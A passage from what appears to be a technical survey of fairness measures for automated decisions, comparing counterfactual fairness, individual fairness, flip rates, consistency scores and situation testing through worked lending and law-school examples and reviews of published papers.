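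For level 2 they assumed a hidden variable, knowledge, that affects GPA, LSAT and first-year grade. In this model race and sex also affect all three, but not knowledge. They estimated each student's knowledge and used only that to predict the grade. For level 3 they predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex, then used the residuals (how far each student was above or below each prediction) to predict the grade. They trained each model on 80 per cent of the students and calculated the root mean squared error (RMSE) on the rest. A lower RMSE means more accurate predictions.

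| Predictor | Inputs | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Latent knowledge (level 2) | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Additive error (level 3) | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

The fair models' errors are only 5 to 6 per cent larger than the full model's. Silva (2024), one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that these data have a low signal-to-noise ratio. When even the full model predicts grades poorly, there is little accuracy to lose. The RMSE also measures agreement with first-year grades that the team considered biased, so part of the full model's advantage may come from reproducing that bias.

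To test the two unfair models, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the latent-knowledge model was true and fitted it to the survey. They used it to generate records with the students' observed race and sex, and again with race or sex changed. They fitted the predictors to both sets and compared the distributions of predicted grades, which should coincide if a predictor is counterfactually fair. The full model's distributions differed for every change of race but hardly for a change of sex, because sex had little effect on GPA and LSAT in the fitted model. The model without race and sex showed the same pattern but was closer to fair.

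This test is lenient because the distributions could match even if changing race raised some students' predictions and lowered as many others. It also assumes that the causal model is correct, so a predictor built from knowledge alone is bound to do well. Kusner and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that researchers normally assess causal methods on simulated data that satisfy the assumptions. That is a reasonable defence of the algorithm, but it does not show whether the predictors are fair to actual law students.

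### The counterfactual flip rate

For yes/no decisions, an auditor can compare individuals directly. The counterfactual flip rate is the share of people whose decision differs from that of their counterfactual twin:

flip rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Ŷ(i) ≠ Ŷ′(i)]

Ŷ′(i) is the decision for person i's twin, and the bracketed term is 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the lender approves scores of 5 or more, and U is spread evenly between 1 and 7 in both groups. People with A = 1 need a U of at least 2, while people with A = 0 need at least 5. Everyone with U between 2 and 5 would get the opposite decision in the other group. They make up half of each group, so the flip rate is 0.5.

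The flip rate doesn't show who benefits. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two rates. The positive switch rate is the share of people with a negative decision whose twin gets a positive one, and the negative switch rate is the share of people with a positive decision whose twin gets a negative one. Among the lender's applicants with A = 0, two thirds are refused and half of the whole group would gain a loan if A were 1, so the positive switch rate is 0.75. Among those with A = 1, five sixths are approved and half of the whole group would lose the loan if A were 0, so the negative switch rate is 0.6. No applicant would lose a loan by switching from A = 0 to A = 1 or gain one by switching the other way.

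If the lender draws lots, a flip rate of zero is stricter than counterfactual fairness. An applicant and a twin with the same chance of approval satisfy counterfactual fairness, but separate lots can give them different decisions. Kusner and colleagues discuss a stricter version that requires the two predictions to be equal with probability 1, which amounts to a flip rate of zero. They preferred the looser version, partly because they doubted that independent randomness is unfair. An auditor can make the flip rate agree with the looser version by using the same lot for the applicant and the twin. If the lender uses a cut-off, the flip rate is instead too lenient, because it misses any change in score that doesn't cross the cut-off.

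### One person, or everyone with the same record

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, argue that the original definition is ambiguous. A unit-level reading requires the outcome to be the same in both worlds for every value of U. A population-level reading requires only that the difference average to zero over the values of U that people with the same record might have, so gains for some people could offset losses for others. Plečko and Bareinboim add that if the formula concerns one particular U, nothing in it is random and the probabilities are redundant.

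Silva replies that the capital U in the formula stands for a random variable, so the intended condition is the one Plečko and Bareinboim call population-level. He still considers it a condition on individuals, since it compares each person with themselves in another world, not with other people who have the same record. He accepts that the two readings can differ, but only in "essentially useless scenarios", such as a predictor that uses a separate source of randomness in each world.

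Silva is right about ordinary classifiers, which don't randomize. Such a classifier gives the same decision to everyone with a given record, so that decision has probability 1 on the left-hand side of the definition. The definition then requires it to have probability 1 on the right-hand side, so all their twins get the same decision and there are no differences to cancel out. With human decisions, two applicants with identical records may meet different loan officers, one who favours their group and one who dislikes it, and these biases can cancel out. An auditor of past decisions therefore has to specify which reading of the definition they are using.

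Plečko and Bareinboim raise three further objections, which apply to both readings. The first is that effects along different routes can cancel. They imagine a company where A is 1 for men and 0 for women, performance is W = −A + U_W, and salary is Y = A + W + U_Y. Women perform one unit better than they would as men, and a biased executive adds one unit to men's pay. Every employee would earn the same salary if their sex were different, so the salaries satisfy counterfactual fairness, although women do better work for the same money.

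Silva objects that this example contains no predictor, and that counterfactual fairness was meant for designing Ŷ, not for diagnosing an existing outcome. But the best counterfactually fair predictor of these salaries is U_W, which equals W + A, so it too would add a unit for men. Silva accepts this result and attributes it to the choice to remove all of A's influence on performance. Anyone who wants to reward performance should use a path-specific version. The example therefore counts against the basic definition, and also against applying the flip rate to past decisions.

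The second objection concerns causes of the protected attribute A. Kusner and colleagues wrote that if race is protected, one would typically expect the mother's race to be protected too. Plečko and Bareinboim take this as a requirement to include every cause of A, which would rule out historical processes that link, for example, race and age without either causing the other. They find such links in both the COMPAS and Adult datasets. Silva replies that no such requirement existed and takes responsibility for the confusing wording. The original text supports him, since it explicitly allows predictors to use causes of A that are not protected.

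The third objection is that nobody can compute the measure from data, and on this point the two sides largely agree.

### What data cannot settle

A complete diagram of which variables cause which is not enough to determine the twins if A affects the outcome through other variables, as it usually does. Plečko and Bareinboim show this with two models that share a diagram and generate the same data but imply different twins, like the lender's X = U + 3A and its far-fetched rival. Kusner and colleagues had conceded in 2017 that even experiments on every variable would leave infinitely many possible sets of equations. They called the untestable part of a model conjecture, to be revised as new measurements arrive.

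Silva identifies what is missing. Each person has one score in the world where A is 0 and another in the world where A is 1, and we only ever observe one of them. Data reveal the average and spread of each score, but not ρ, the correlation between the two. Suppose the lender's scores follow bell curves with the same spread, averaging 4 when A = 0 and 7 when A = 1. For the applicant with A = 1 and a score of 5, the twin's expected score is

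4 + ρ(5 − 7) = 4 − 2ρ

If ρ is 1, the twin scores exactly 2, as in the lender's equation. If ρ is 0.5, the twin scores 3 on average, and if ρ is 0, 4 on average. If ρ is −1, the twin scores 6. All four values of ρ fit the same data.

Data can sometimes show that a decision isn't counterfactually fair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) shows that if sex and admission have no common causes, counterfactual fairness implies equal admission rates, so unequal rates are evidence against it. Equal rates don't confirm it, although *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) suggests they do. For example, a lender who scores applicants by their position within their own group achieves parity whatever ρ is, but treats every applicant like their twin only if ρ is 1.

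### Working with uncertain equations

One response, which Russell and colleagues proposed in 2017, is to require approximate fairness under several causal models at once. As Duong and colleagues summarise the method, the analyst lists plausible models and trains a predictor to give people and their twins similar predictions under all of them. *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (2018) instead combines the models into one.

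The lender's two models show why fairness across models needs to be approximate. For the applicant who scored 5, one model gives a twin who scored 2 and the other gives a twin who scored 6. A predictor that is exactly fair under both models must therefore treat scores of 2 and 6 alike within the group A = 0, which makes it nearly useless for lending. Including even one implausible model can make an exactly fair predictor much less useful.

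An analyst can also report bounds. If the lender is confident that ρ lies between 0.5 and 1, the applicant's twin has an expected score between 2 and 3. Kilbertus and colleagues (2019, reviewed by Valério and colleagues) keep the causal diagram fixed and calculate how unfair a predictor could be under a given amount of unmeasured confounding. Silva wants to see much more work on bounds. When only part of the diagram is known, a method by Zuo and colleagues identifies features that A cannot have caused, which can then be used to build a level 1 predictor.

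Valério and colleagues deal with uncertainty about the diagram. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ diagrams, so they ran an algorithm that infers diagrams from data on up to 100 resampled versions of each dataset. They kept every diagram compatible with the results, fitted equations to each, and computed the switch rates under all of them. On COMPAS they trained three classifiers without race as an input and assumed only that race, age and sex do not cause one another and that no other variable causes them. Changing white defendants to Black turned between 27 and 42 per cent of predictions of no reoffending into predictions of reoffending, depending on the classifier. The 95 per cent intervals were at most five percentage points wide.

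Those intervals are narrower than our knowledge justifies. Every model in the collection is linear, has no hidden common causes and gives the twin the same error terms as the person, which amounts to setting ρ to 1. The intervals also depend on the analyst's restrictions. On artificial data with two features, logistic regression had a positive switch rate of 0.58 when the team assumed only that A came first. When they also ruled out any direct effect of A on one feature, the rate fell to 0.004, with an interval from 0 to 0.067. A mistaken restriction can therefore make a biased classifier look fair with high confidence.

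Other researchers try to avoid using a causal diagram. Duong and colleagues train an encoder to compress each record into a representation, so that a predictor given only this representation does as well as one also given the protected attributes. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) compares explanations of credit decisions across groups by matching applicants with nearest neighbours of similar merit. But by Silva's argument, a representation can be statistically independent of A and still differ between a person and their twin. Matching also doesn't compare an applicant with their twin, since even a neighbour of similar merit is a different person.

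Software has made the calculation easier, though not always reliable. Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction* describes an open-source Python library that Amazon presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025. The user supplies a diagram, and the library fits the equations and compares predictions under the observed and changed attributes. This takes about ten seconds per person, or one second with parallel processing. Mahajan applied the library to the law school data with a model that used GPA, LSAT, race and gender. White students' predicted grades were on average 0.978 higher than Black students', and the library attributed about 0.55 of this to a direct effect, 0.43 to an indirect effect and none to common causes. Yet the counterfactual fairness score was 0.001, and Mahajan concludes that the model is fair to individuals but not to groups.

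These figures conflict. If nothing but race explains the gap, changing Black students' race to white should raise their predictions by about 0.978 on average. Mahajan also reports that the same change raises predictions by 0.50 when race is not an input, and presents this as a case where deleting race makes a model less fair. But 0.50 is smaller than 0.978, so by this comparison deleting race makes the model fairer. This agrees with the earlier finding by Kusner and colleagues that the model without race came closer to fairness.

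### Path-specific versions

Sometimes part of the protected attribute's influence seems acceptable. In the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of women than of men, and women tended to apply to more competitive courses. Kusner and colleagues suggest that if applicants choose their course freely, the difference in admissions this causes is not unfair, but a direct effect of sex on the decision would be unfair. Their path-dependent definition keeps features on the acceptable routes at their actual values and changes A only along the unfair routes. Here, the prediction must stay the same when we change an applicant's sex and keep their course the same, so a predictor may use course but not sex. The same approach resolves the salary example. If the company accepts the route through performance, it can pay according to W alone, and women earn more for better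 work.

A single feature can lie on both kinds of route. Suppose sex affects a student's choice of course, which affects their grade, and biased marking makes sex affect the grade directly as well. Silva explains that a predictor can accept the first route and block the second by using the student's actual course and the grade they would have received on it if the markers had treated everyone as, say, male. Computing that grade also requires an equation that can't be fully checked against data, and Silva again recommends bounds.

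An analyst also has to decide which routes are acceptable. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) calls the features on acceptable routes "policy-accepted mediators", which leaves the decision to whoever makes the policy. Kusner and colleagues judged that an applicant's free choice of what to study outweighs any cultural pressures behind it. Someone who thinks schools steer girls away from certain subjects could accept the same equations and still consider that route unfair.

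## When similarity is defined causally, one follows from the other

Individual fairness leaves open how to measure the distance between two people, and a causal model can supply a measure. Kusner and colleagues suggested this when they proposed counterfactual fairness. They saw the principle's generality as a strength and the lack of a unified way to define similarity as a weakness. They noted the classical link between counterfactuals and distances between possible worlds. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, "if it had rained, they would have cancelled the match" is true if they cancel it in the rainy worlds most similar to ours.

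The proposal applies to predictors that are a fixed function of a set of variables W. We can count two people as similar if they have the same W, and choose W so that treating them equally is also counterfactually fair. The lender can use U as W. The applicant with A = 1 and a score of 5 then counts as similar to a customer with A = 0 and a score of 2, because both have U = 2. But to apply the Lipschitz condition, we also need distances between people whose U differs.

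### Neighbours as stand-ins for twins

A researcher who wants to know what a drug did for a patient can't observe the same patient without the drug. In statistical matching, the researcher finds an untreated patient who was similar before treatment and uses that patient's outcome instead. Loftus and colleagues argue that individual fairness resembles matching, with the protected attribute in place of the drug. A close neighbour from the other group is used in place of the counterfactual twin, and the distance d determines who is close.

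The argument works only if the distance uses variables that A does not cause. A medical researcher can measure blood pressure before the first dose, but race precedes almost everything a lender records. Matching on credit score would pair the applicant with someone who has the same score but a different U. Matching on U pairs the applicant with someone whose score is 2, the same as the twin's. Computing consistency from recorded features therefore matches people on the wrong variables whenever A affects those features.

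Matching also works better for averages than for individuals. If each match is slightly off, the errors may cancel out when a drug's effect is averaged over many patients, but they can't cancel out when one applicant complains of unfair treatment, because the complaint depends on a single match.

Loftus and colleagues point out that matching concerns only the closest pairs, while individual fairness covers all pairs, including two members of the same group. They also say that individual fairness encourages different predictions for people who are not close, but the Lipschitz condition only permits such differences, since giving everyone the same chance also satisfies it.

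### A distance built from background variables

A causal distance is zero between a person and their counterfactual twin and grows with differences in background variables. Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, construct one by rewriting each record. They keep the protected attribute as it is and replace every other feature with its background variable. They call the set of rewritten records the semi-latent space, because each record is part observed and part hidden. The lender's record (A, X) becomes (A, X − 3A), and the simplest causal distance between two people is the difference between their values of U:

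| Person | A | Score | U | Feature distance from applicant | Causal distance from applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Applicant's twin | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Customer with the same score | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

To find a twin in the semi-latent space, we change A, leave everything else alone and convert the result back into an ordinary record.

*Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2024) shows that replacing A with its background variable too can fail when A has causes of its own. In its example, one variable is either 1 or −1, and the protected attribute equals that variable multiplied by a background variable that is 0 or 1. Someone for whom both variables are 1 has a twin whose protected attribute is −1. The original equations can't produce the twin's record, because the protected attribute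 can only be 0 or 1 when the first variable is 1. No background values correspond to the twin, so its distance from the original person can't be computed.

The 2024 paper also defines a causal distance by two properties:

1. The distance between two people is zero if they are counterfactual twins, and only then.
2. If we gradually alter the background variables of a person's unprotected features, the distance between the original and the altered person changes continuously, without jumps.

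The paper's formula for the first property omits "only then", but the paper includes it when describing the property in words and in one of its proofs. Without those words, a distance of zero between all applicants would satisfy the property, and the Lipschitz condition would then require the lender to treat them all alike.

Ehyaei and colleagues prove that every causal distance depends only on the background variables of the unprotected features. Write (a, u) for a person with protected attribute a and background variables u. The proof uses the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route:

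d((a, u), (b, w)) ≤ d((a, u), (a′, u)) + d((a′, u), (b, w)) = d((a′, u), (b, w))

The first term in the middle expression is the distance between two twins, which is zero. Swapping a and a′ gives the reverse inequality, so changing the first person's protected attribute leaves the distance unchanged. The same argument applies to the second person's, so the distance depends only on u and w.

This determines how to treat A but not how to weigh everything else. If U covered both prompt payment and job security, someone would still have to decide how much each matters to a lender. Ehyaei and colleagues assume that experts supply a distance for each background variable, so experts must still do part of the task that Dwork and colleagues gave to a regulator.

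### The proof, and why it doesn't reverse

Suppose a predictor satisfies the Lipschitz condition for a causal distance, with any constant L. Take a person i and their counterfactual twin i′.

1. By the first property, d(i, i′) = 0.
2. By the Lipschitz condition, |Ŷ(i) − Ŷ(i′)| ≤ L × 0 = 0.
3. The two predictions are therefore equal. If they are chances of approval, equal chances mean the same distribution of decisions, as counterfactual fairness requires.

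This holds for every person and every value that A could take, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. The 2023 paper by Ehyaei and colleagues gives essentially this proof. The size of L doesn't matter because L multiplies zero.

For example, the lender could set the chance of approval at (X − 3A − 1)/6, which rises from 0 to 1 as U rises from 1 to 7. This rule meets the condition with L = 1/6 and gives the applicant and their twin the same chance, 1/6. The earlier rule, which sets the chance at X/10, meets the condition for the feature distance with L = 0.1. But it gives the applicant a chance of 0.5 and the twin a chance of 0.2. Since their causal distance is zero, this rule can't meet the condition for the causal distance with any L.

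The converse does not hold, because counterfactual fairness does not limit how treatment varies with U. A lender who approves everyone with a U of at least 2 treats every applicant the same as their twin, but gives opposite decisions to people with U = 1.99 and U = 2. No finite L works for all pairs on opposite sides of the cutoff. Approving everyone whose U has an even second decimal digit would also be counterfactually fair, because a person and their twin share that digit.

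The counterexample in the 2023 paper uses two features that A does not affect and a classifier that approves people when the features add up to more than 5. Ehyaei and colleagues show that the classifier is counterfactually fair but do not complete the argument. Two people whose features add up to just under and just over 5 complete it, because the classifier approves only the second.

Counterfactual fairness does not impose a Lipschitz condition within each group. Suppose a counterfactually fair predictor also satisfies the Lipschitz condition for the causal distance whenever two people have the same A. For i and j from different groups, let i′ be i's twin in j's group. The predictor gives i and i′ the same prediction, and both are the same distance from j. Since i′ and j have the same A, their predictions differ by at most L times that distance, and so do those of i and j. The Lipschitz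 condition for a causal distance is thus equivalent to counterfactual fairness plus the same condition within each group.

### CAPI fairness

Ehyaei and colleagues call their combined criterion CAPI fairness, after "causal adversarial perturbation", their term for the set of records within a given causal distance of a person. It requires the Lipschitz condition to hold for a causal distance with L = 1. They prove that it implies both counterfactual fairness and adversarial robustness, which here means that small changes to a person's background variables change the prediction only slightly. Neither property alone implies CAPI fairness.

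For yes/no classifiers, they choose a radius Δ and measure the unfair area, which is the share of people who have somebody within causal distance Δ with the opposite decision. That somebody can be any record the causal model allows, even one that isn't in the data. When Δ = 0, only counterfactual twins are close enough to count, so the unfair area equals the counterfactual flip rate.

With a cut-off at a score of 5 and U spread evenly between 1 and 7, the lender's decision flips for people with U between 2 and 5, giving a flip rate of 0.5. If Δ is 0.3, the unfair area extends 0.3 beyond each end of that range, from 1.7 to 5.3, and rises to 0.6. A lender who approves everyone with a U of at least 2 has a flip rate of zero but an unfair area of 0.1, covering people with U between 1.7 and 2.3. With continuous features, a lender can shrink this border region but can't remove it without treating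 everybody alike.

The flip rate is easier to remove. A twin's twin is the original person, so people whose decisions flip come in pairs, one approved and one refused. Ehyaei and colleagues point out that changing every refusal in these pairs to an approval brings the flip rate to zero. The lender with the cut-off at 5 would then also approve the half of the A = 0 group with scores between 2 and 5, and so would approve everyone with a U of at least 2. Because this rule still has a border, the team also developed a training method that penalises both kinds of unfairness, and tested it on real and artificial data.

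For linear causal models and linear classifiers, they derive a test of counterfactual fairness in which changing A, with all its effects on other features, must leave the classifier's weighted sum unchanged. They conclude that a classifier that passes must rely only on variables that A does not cause, but this overlooks that A's effects can cancel out, as they do in the lender's X − 3A.

### When consistency equals one minus the flip rate

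The same link connects the two statistics. Suppose an auditor computes consistency with a causal distance and k = 1, from a pool that contains everyone's twin. Suppose also that people do not count as their own neighbours and that no two members of a group have the same U. Each person's nearest neighbour is then their twin, at distance zero, and the formula becomes

consistency = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ |Ŷ(i) − Ŷ′(i)|

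where Ŷ′(i) is again the decision for i's twin. For yes/no decisions, the sum divided by N is the flip rate, so consistency equals one minus the flip rate.

As a check, take two people with U = 2, one from each group, and two people with U = 6, also one from each group. The first pair score 5 and 2, and the second pair score 9 and 6. A cut-off at 5 approves everyone except the person who scores 2. Each person's nearest neighbour is the other member of their pair. The decisions differ within the first pair and match within the second, so consistency and the flip rate are both 0.5.

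The equality depends on how neighbours are chosen. It fails in AIF360, which counts people as their own neighbours. The program may also pair two members of the same group who have identical records, and their matching decisions would then hide any disagreement with their twins. A larger k also breaks the equality. In a large pool where both groups are equally common at every U, about half of a person's neighbours belong to their own group, so someone whose decision flips has a gap of about 0.5 instead of 1. The lender with a flip rate of 0.5 would get a consistency of about 0.75 instead of 0.5. An auditor can avoid these problems by looking for neighbours only in the other group.

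Real pools rarely contain anybody's exact twin. The auditor can calculate the twins from the causal model and add them to the pool, but every comparison then relies on the causal model, and computing the flip rate directly would be simpler.

### What the link requires

Everything so far assumes that the causal model is correct and that each record determines the person's background variables U. The 2023 and 2024 papers by Ehyaei and colleagues also assume that the features have no hidden common causes. If a record leaves U uncertain, there is no single distance between that applicant and anyone else, so the proof, which requires one, does not apply.

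If the predictor meets the Lipschitz condition, small errors in the equations can cause only limited differences between the predictions for an applicant and their counterfactual twin. Suppose the true advantage of having A = 1 is 2 points, but the lender believes it is 3. The applicant who scored 5 then has U = 3, and their twin scores 3. The lender's faulty distance puts the two 1 apart, so their predictions can differ by at most L, or 1/6 under the gradual rule above. With a threshold on the estimated U, the same error could turn an approval into a refusal. This is a practical reason to require the Lipschitz condition as well as counterfactual fairness.

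Larger errors are harder to exclude, because models that fit the same data and experiments can imply different twins. The lender's two rival models both place the applicant who scored 5 at distance zero from somebody with A = 0, but that person scored 2 in one model and 6 in the other. Ehyaei and colleagues use a similar pair of models to show that whenever A affects other variables, nobody who lacks the true equations can be sure of learning a causal distance, even from unlimited observations or experiments.

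As an alternative, the 2024 paper trains neural networks on examples of similarity. These can be pairs of people with a stated distance, pairs labelled as close or not close, or groups of three labelled to show which two are closer. The networks need no equations, but whoever labels the examples must already know which people count as twins. In the experiments, the team generated the labels from causal models they had chosen. With real people, the labellers would have to judge how race or sex shaped a record.

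### Situation testing

Courts and equality bodies have their own way of comparing similar people. In situation testing, an investigator sends out pairs of applicants who match in everything relevant except, say, ethnicity, and sees whether an employer or landlord treats them differently. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, turned this into a search through past decisions. For each member of a protected group, whom we can call the complainant, the method works as follows:

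1. Find the k most similar members of the complainant's own group, the control group.
2. Find the k most similar members of the other group, the test group.
3. Subtract the share of refusals in the test group from the share in the control group. This difference is Δp.
4. If Δp is significantly above an agreed limit, often zero, mark the case as possible discrimination.

Luong and colleagues also use the results for prevention, by changing the decisions in the marked cases before training a classifier on the data.

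Like consistency, this method uses nearest neighbours, but it considers the two groups separately. Suppose a lender refuses every woman and approves every man among people with similar records. If a woman's neighbours are half women and half men, her consistency is 0.5, but it could also be 0.5 because she is close to an ordinary cut-off. Her Δp is 1, which shows that the decisions divide by sex and favour men.

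This test has the same weakness as matching on recorded features. Take an applicant with A = 0 and a score of 4, whom the lender refuses because the cut-off is 5. The test group contains people with A = 1 and scores of about 4. The lender refuses them too, so Δp is zero. But the applicant's twin would score 7 and get the loan.

### Moving the test group to the twin

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) keeps the control group but searches for the test group around the complainant's counterfactual twin. For the applicant who scored 4, the test group is now people with A = 1 who score about 7. The lender approved all of them, so Δp is 1. The causal model links the two groups, so the distance, which still uses recorded features, only compares people within the same group. In a model like the lender's, equal features within a group imply equal background variables.

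They tried the method on an artificial bank with 5,000 applicants, including 1,712 women. The equations lowered women's salaries and account balances, and the bank approved anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeded $225,000. With k = 15, ordinary situation testing found 55 cases of possible discrimination, and the counterfactual version found 288, including those 55. For the women identified only by the counterfactual version, the comparison men had a refusal rate of 99 per cent under ordinary testing, but 5 per cent when they were chosen for their similarity to the women's counterfactual twins.

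The team built this bank to disadvantage women through their records, so a large difference is unsurprising. The law school data are a better check on the explanation. Alvarez and Ruggieri applied an invented admission rule, based on typical entry marks at Yale, to the 21,790 students whom Kusner and colleagues had studied. For race, the number of cases rose from 33 with ordinary testing to 256 with the counterfactual version, but for sex it rose only from 77 to 78. In the model Kusner and colleagues fitted, sex had little effect on grades and test scores. If that is also true here, a woman's twin has nearly the same record as she does, and the two methods search among nearly the same records.

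Alvarez and Ruggieri present their method as a way to attach confidence intervals to counterfactual fairness, because courts want evidence that a single comparison is not a fluke. If p_c and p_t are the shares of refusals in the control and test groups, the lower limit at the 5 per cent significance level is

Δp − 1.645 × √((p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)) / k)

The case is significant if this limit is above zero. For the comparison with counterfactual fairness, the complainant joins the control group and the twin joins the test group, so each group has k + 1 members.

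The interval measures how much decisions vary among neighbours. It doesn't allow for errors in the causal model, which are the main source of doubt about any twin. It is also unreliable when the decisions within each group are unanimous. For one woman in the bank data, all 16 people in the control group were refused and all 16 in the test group were approved. Both terms under the root are then zero, so the interval shrinks to the single value 1 and shows no uncertainty despite the small samples. Alvarez and Ruggieri mention exact methods for small samples, which would avoid this.

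They also show that a classifier can treat a complainant like her twin and still be discriminatory by their definition, or treat the two differently and not be. If the bank refuses both a woman and her twin but approves most men close to the twin, Δp is positive. In the bank data with k = 15, the method flagged all 376 women who were refused a loan that their twins would have received, and 44 others.

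The bank had not refused any of those 44 women. Their test groups, which included the twins, contained no refusals, so every twin would have got a loan. If the bank had refused any of these women, she would have been among the 376. The method detected that the bank had refused other women with similar records. This may be useful evidence of a pattern, but it is not evidence that the bank would have treated these 44 women better as men.

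Conversely, some women with a real grievance do not get significant results. The bank refused one woman whose twin it would have approved, but it had also refused all 15 of the men closest to the twin. Her Δp was 0.06, with a lower limit of −0.04, so her result was not significant. Of the 376 women whose twins would have fared better, 241 had significant results at k = 15.

The choice of k determines what the audit measures. With no neighbours, it compares only the complainant and her twin, as counterfactual fairness prescribes. If k grows until the groups include everybody, Δp becomes the difference between women's and men's overall refusal rates, which is zero under demographic parity. Between k = 15 and k = 250, the number of cases in the bank data, not counting the complainants and twins, rose from 288 to 534 as the comparisons included people less and less like the complainant.

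## Where the two measures disagree

Auditors who compute consistency rarely have a causal distance, so they measure distance on recorded features such as credit scores. A classifier can then score perfectly on counterfactual fairness and badly on consistency, or the reverse.

### Eight applicants and five rules

Suppose the lender has eight applicants, four with A = 0 and four with A = 1. In each group the values of U are 1, 2, 4 and 5, and scores follow X = U + 3A. The applicants with A = 0 therefore score 1, 2, 4 and 5, and those with A = 1 score 4, 5, 7 and 8. Every applicant has a twin in the pool with the same U and the other value of A. For example, the applicant with A = 1 and a score of 4 is the twin of the applicant with A = 0 and a score of 1, because both have U = 1.

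Rule F approves everyone whose U is at least 4. An applicant and their twin have the same U, so the flip rate is 0. For consistency, we use k = 1, measure distance on X and don't count people as their own neighbours. The applicants who score 1 and 2 are each other's nearest neighbours, as are those who score 7 and 8. Rule F refuses the first pair and approves the second. The two applicants who score 4 are also nearest neighbours, but rule F approves the one with A = 0, whose U is 4, and refuses the one with A = 1, whose U is 1. The same thing happens to the two who score 5. Four of the eight applicants therefore get a different decision from their nearest neighbour, so consistency is 0.5.

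Rule G approves everyone who scores at least 4. Both people who score 4 now get the loan, as do both who score 5, and consistency is 1. But the applicants with A = 0 who score 1 and 2 would have scored 4 and 5 with A = 1, and rule G would have approved them. Their twins, who have A = 1 and score 4 and 5, would have been rejected with A = 0 because their scores would have dropped to 1 and 2. Four of the eight decisions flip, so the flip rate is 0.5.

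The table adds three more rules and three other ways of choosing neighbours:

| Rule | Approves if | Flip rate | Consistency: X, k = 1 | U, k = 1 | Own group only, k = 1 | U, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | U is at least 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G | X is at least 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| H | A = 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| J | U is 1 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| K | X is 4 or 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

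When distance is measured on U and k = 1, each applicant's nearest neighbour is their twin, so consistency equals one minus the flip rate for every rule. If neighbours come only from the applicant's own group, rules F, G, H and K all have a consistency of 1. Rule H openly discriminates, but it treats everyone within a group alike, so an auditor who checks only this score will miss the discrimination.

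Rule J is erratic, approving applicants with U = 1 and U = 5 but refusing those with U = 2 and U = 4. It gives everybody the same decision as their twin, so its flip rate is 0. With distance on U and k = 3, an applicant's neighbours are their twin, who got the same decision, and the two people one point away, who got the opposite one. Consistency is therefore 1/3, even though the distance is causal. Rule H, which decides by group membership alone, also scores 1/3 on this version, so consistency does not distinguish it from rule J, which ignores group membership.

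Rule K approves applicants whose scores fall within a band, as an employer might if it rejected both the unqualified and the overqualified. The rule doesn't use A, it gives applicants with equal scores the same decision, and its consistency on X is 1. But all eight decisions flip, because the approved applicants are the two with the highest U in one group and the two with the lowest U in the other.

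With distance on X, only two rules get a perfect result on both measures: approving everybody and refusing everybody. To get a perfect result on both, a rule's decisions must depend only on U. The applicants who score 1 and 2 are neighbours, so U = 1 and U = 2 must get the same decision. The two people who score 4 have U = 4 and U = 1, and the two who score 5 have U = 5 and U = 2, so each of these pairs must also get the same decision. All four values of U must therefore get the same decision.

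The lender has to decide which refused applicant has the stronger complaint. Under rule F, the applicant who scores 4 is refused while somebody with the same score gets a loan. Under rule G, the applicant who scores 1 is refused but would have got a loan had they belonged to the other group. Neither measure can determine whether the three extra points are an unearned advantage, which would make the second complaint stronger, or reflect a real difference in ability to repay, which would make the first stronger.

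### How far apart the measures can be

For gradual scores, the size of A's effect limits the disagreement. Suppose the score uses X alone and satisfies the Lipschitz condition on X with constant L, and suppose changing A shifts anybody's X by at most c. A person and their twin are then at most c apart, so

|Ŷ(i) − Ŷ(i′)| ≤ Lc

If the chance of approval is X/10, then L is 0.1 and c is 3, so the gap can't exceed 0.3, and in the lender's model it is exactly 0.3 for everyone.

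Now suppose instead that the score uses U alone and satisfies the condition on U. Take two people, i and j, whose values of X are within τ of each other. Removing the effect of A moves them at most c further apart, so their values of U differ by at most τ + c, and

|Ŷ(i) − Ŷ(j)| ≤ L(τ + c)

With a chance of (U − 1)/6 and neighbours within one point, two neighbours' chances can differ by at most (1 + 3)/6, or 2/3. Some pairs reach this limit, such as an applicant with A = 0 and a score of 5, who has U = 5 and a chance of 2/3, and an applicant with A = 1 and a score of 4, who has U = 1 and a chance of 0.

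As c shrinks, the first limit falls to zero and the second falls to Lτ, the ordinary limit on the gap between neighbours. A gradual score that does well on one measure must then do well on the other. A cut-off has no finite L, but disagreement still becomes rarer as c shrinks. If U is spread evenly between 1 and 7 and the cut-off is a score of 5, decisions flip for everyone in a band of U that is c wide. The flip rate is therefore c/6, which is 0.5 when c is 3 and 0.05 when c is 0.3.

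However, c is a causal quantity, and the data alone do not determine it. Under the lender's far-fetched rival model, X = 11 − U for people with A = 1, so someone with U = 1 would score 1 in one group and 10 in the other. This model fits the same data but makes c equal to 9.

### A small group inside a large average

These limits apply when A affects the score only through X, or not at all. If the lender uses A directly, the measures can disagree even when c is zero.

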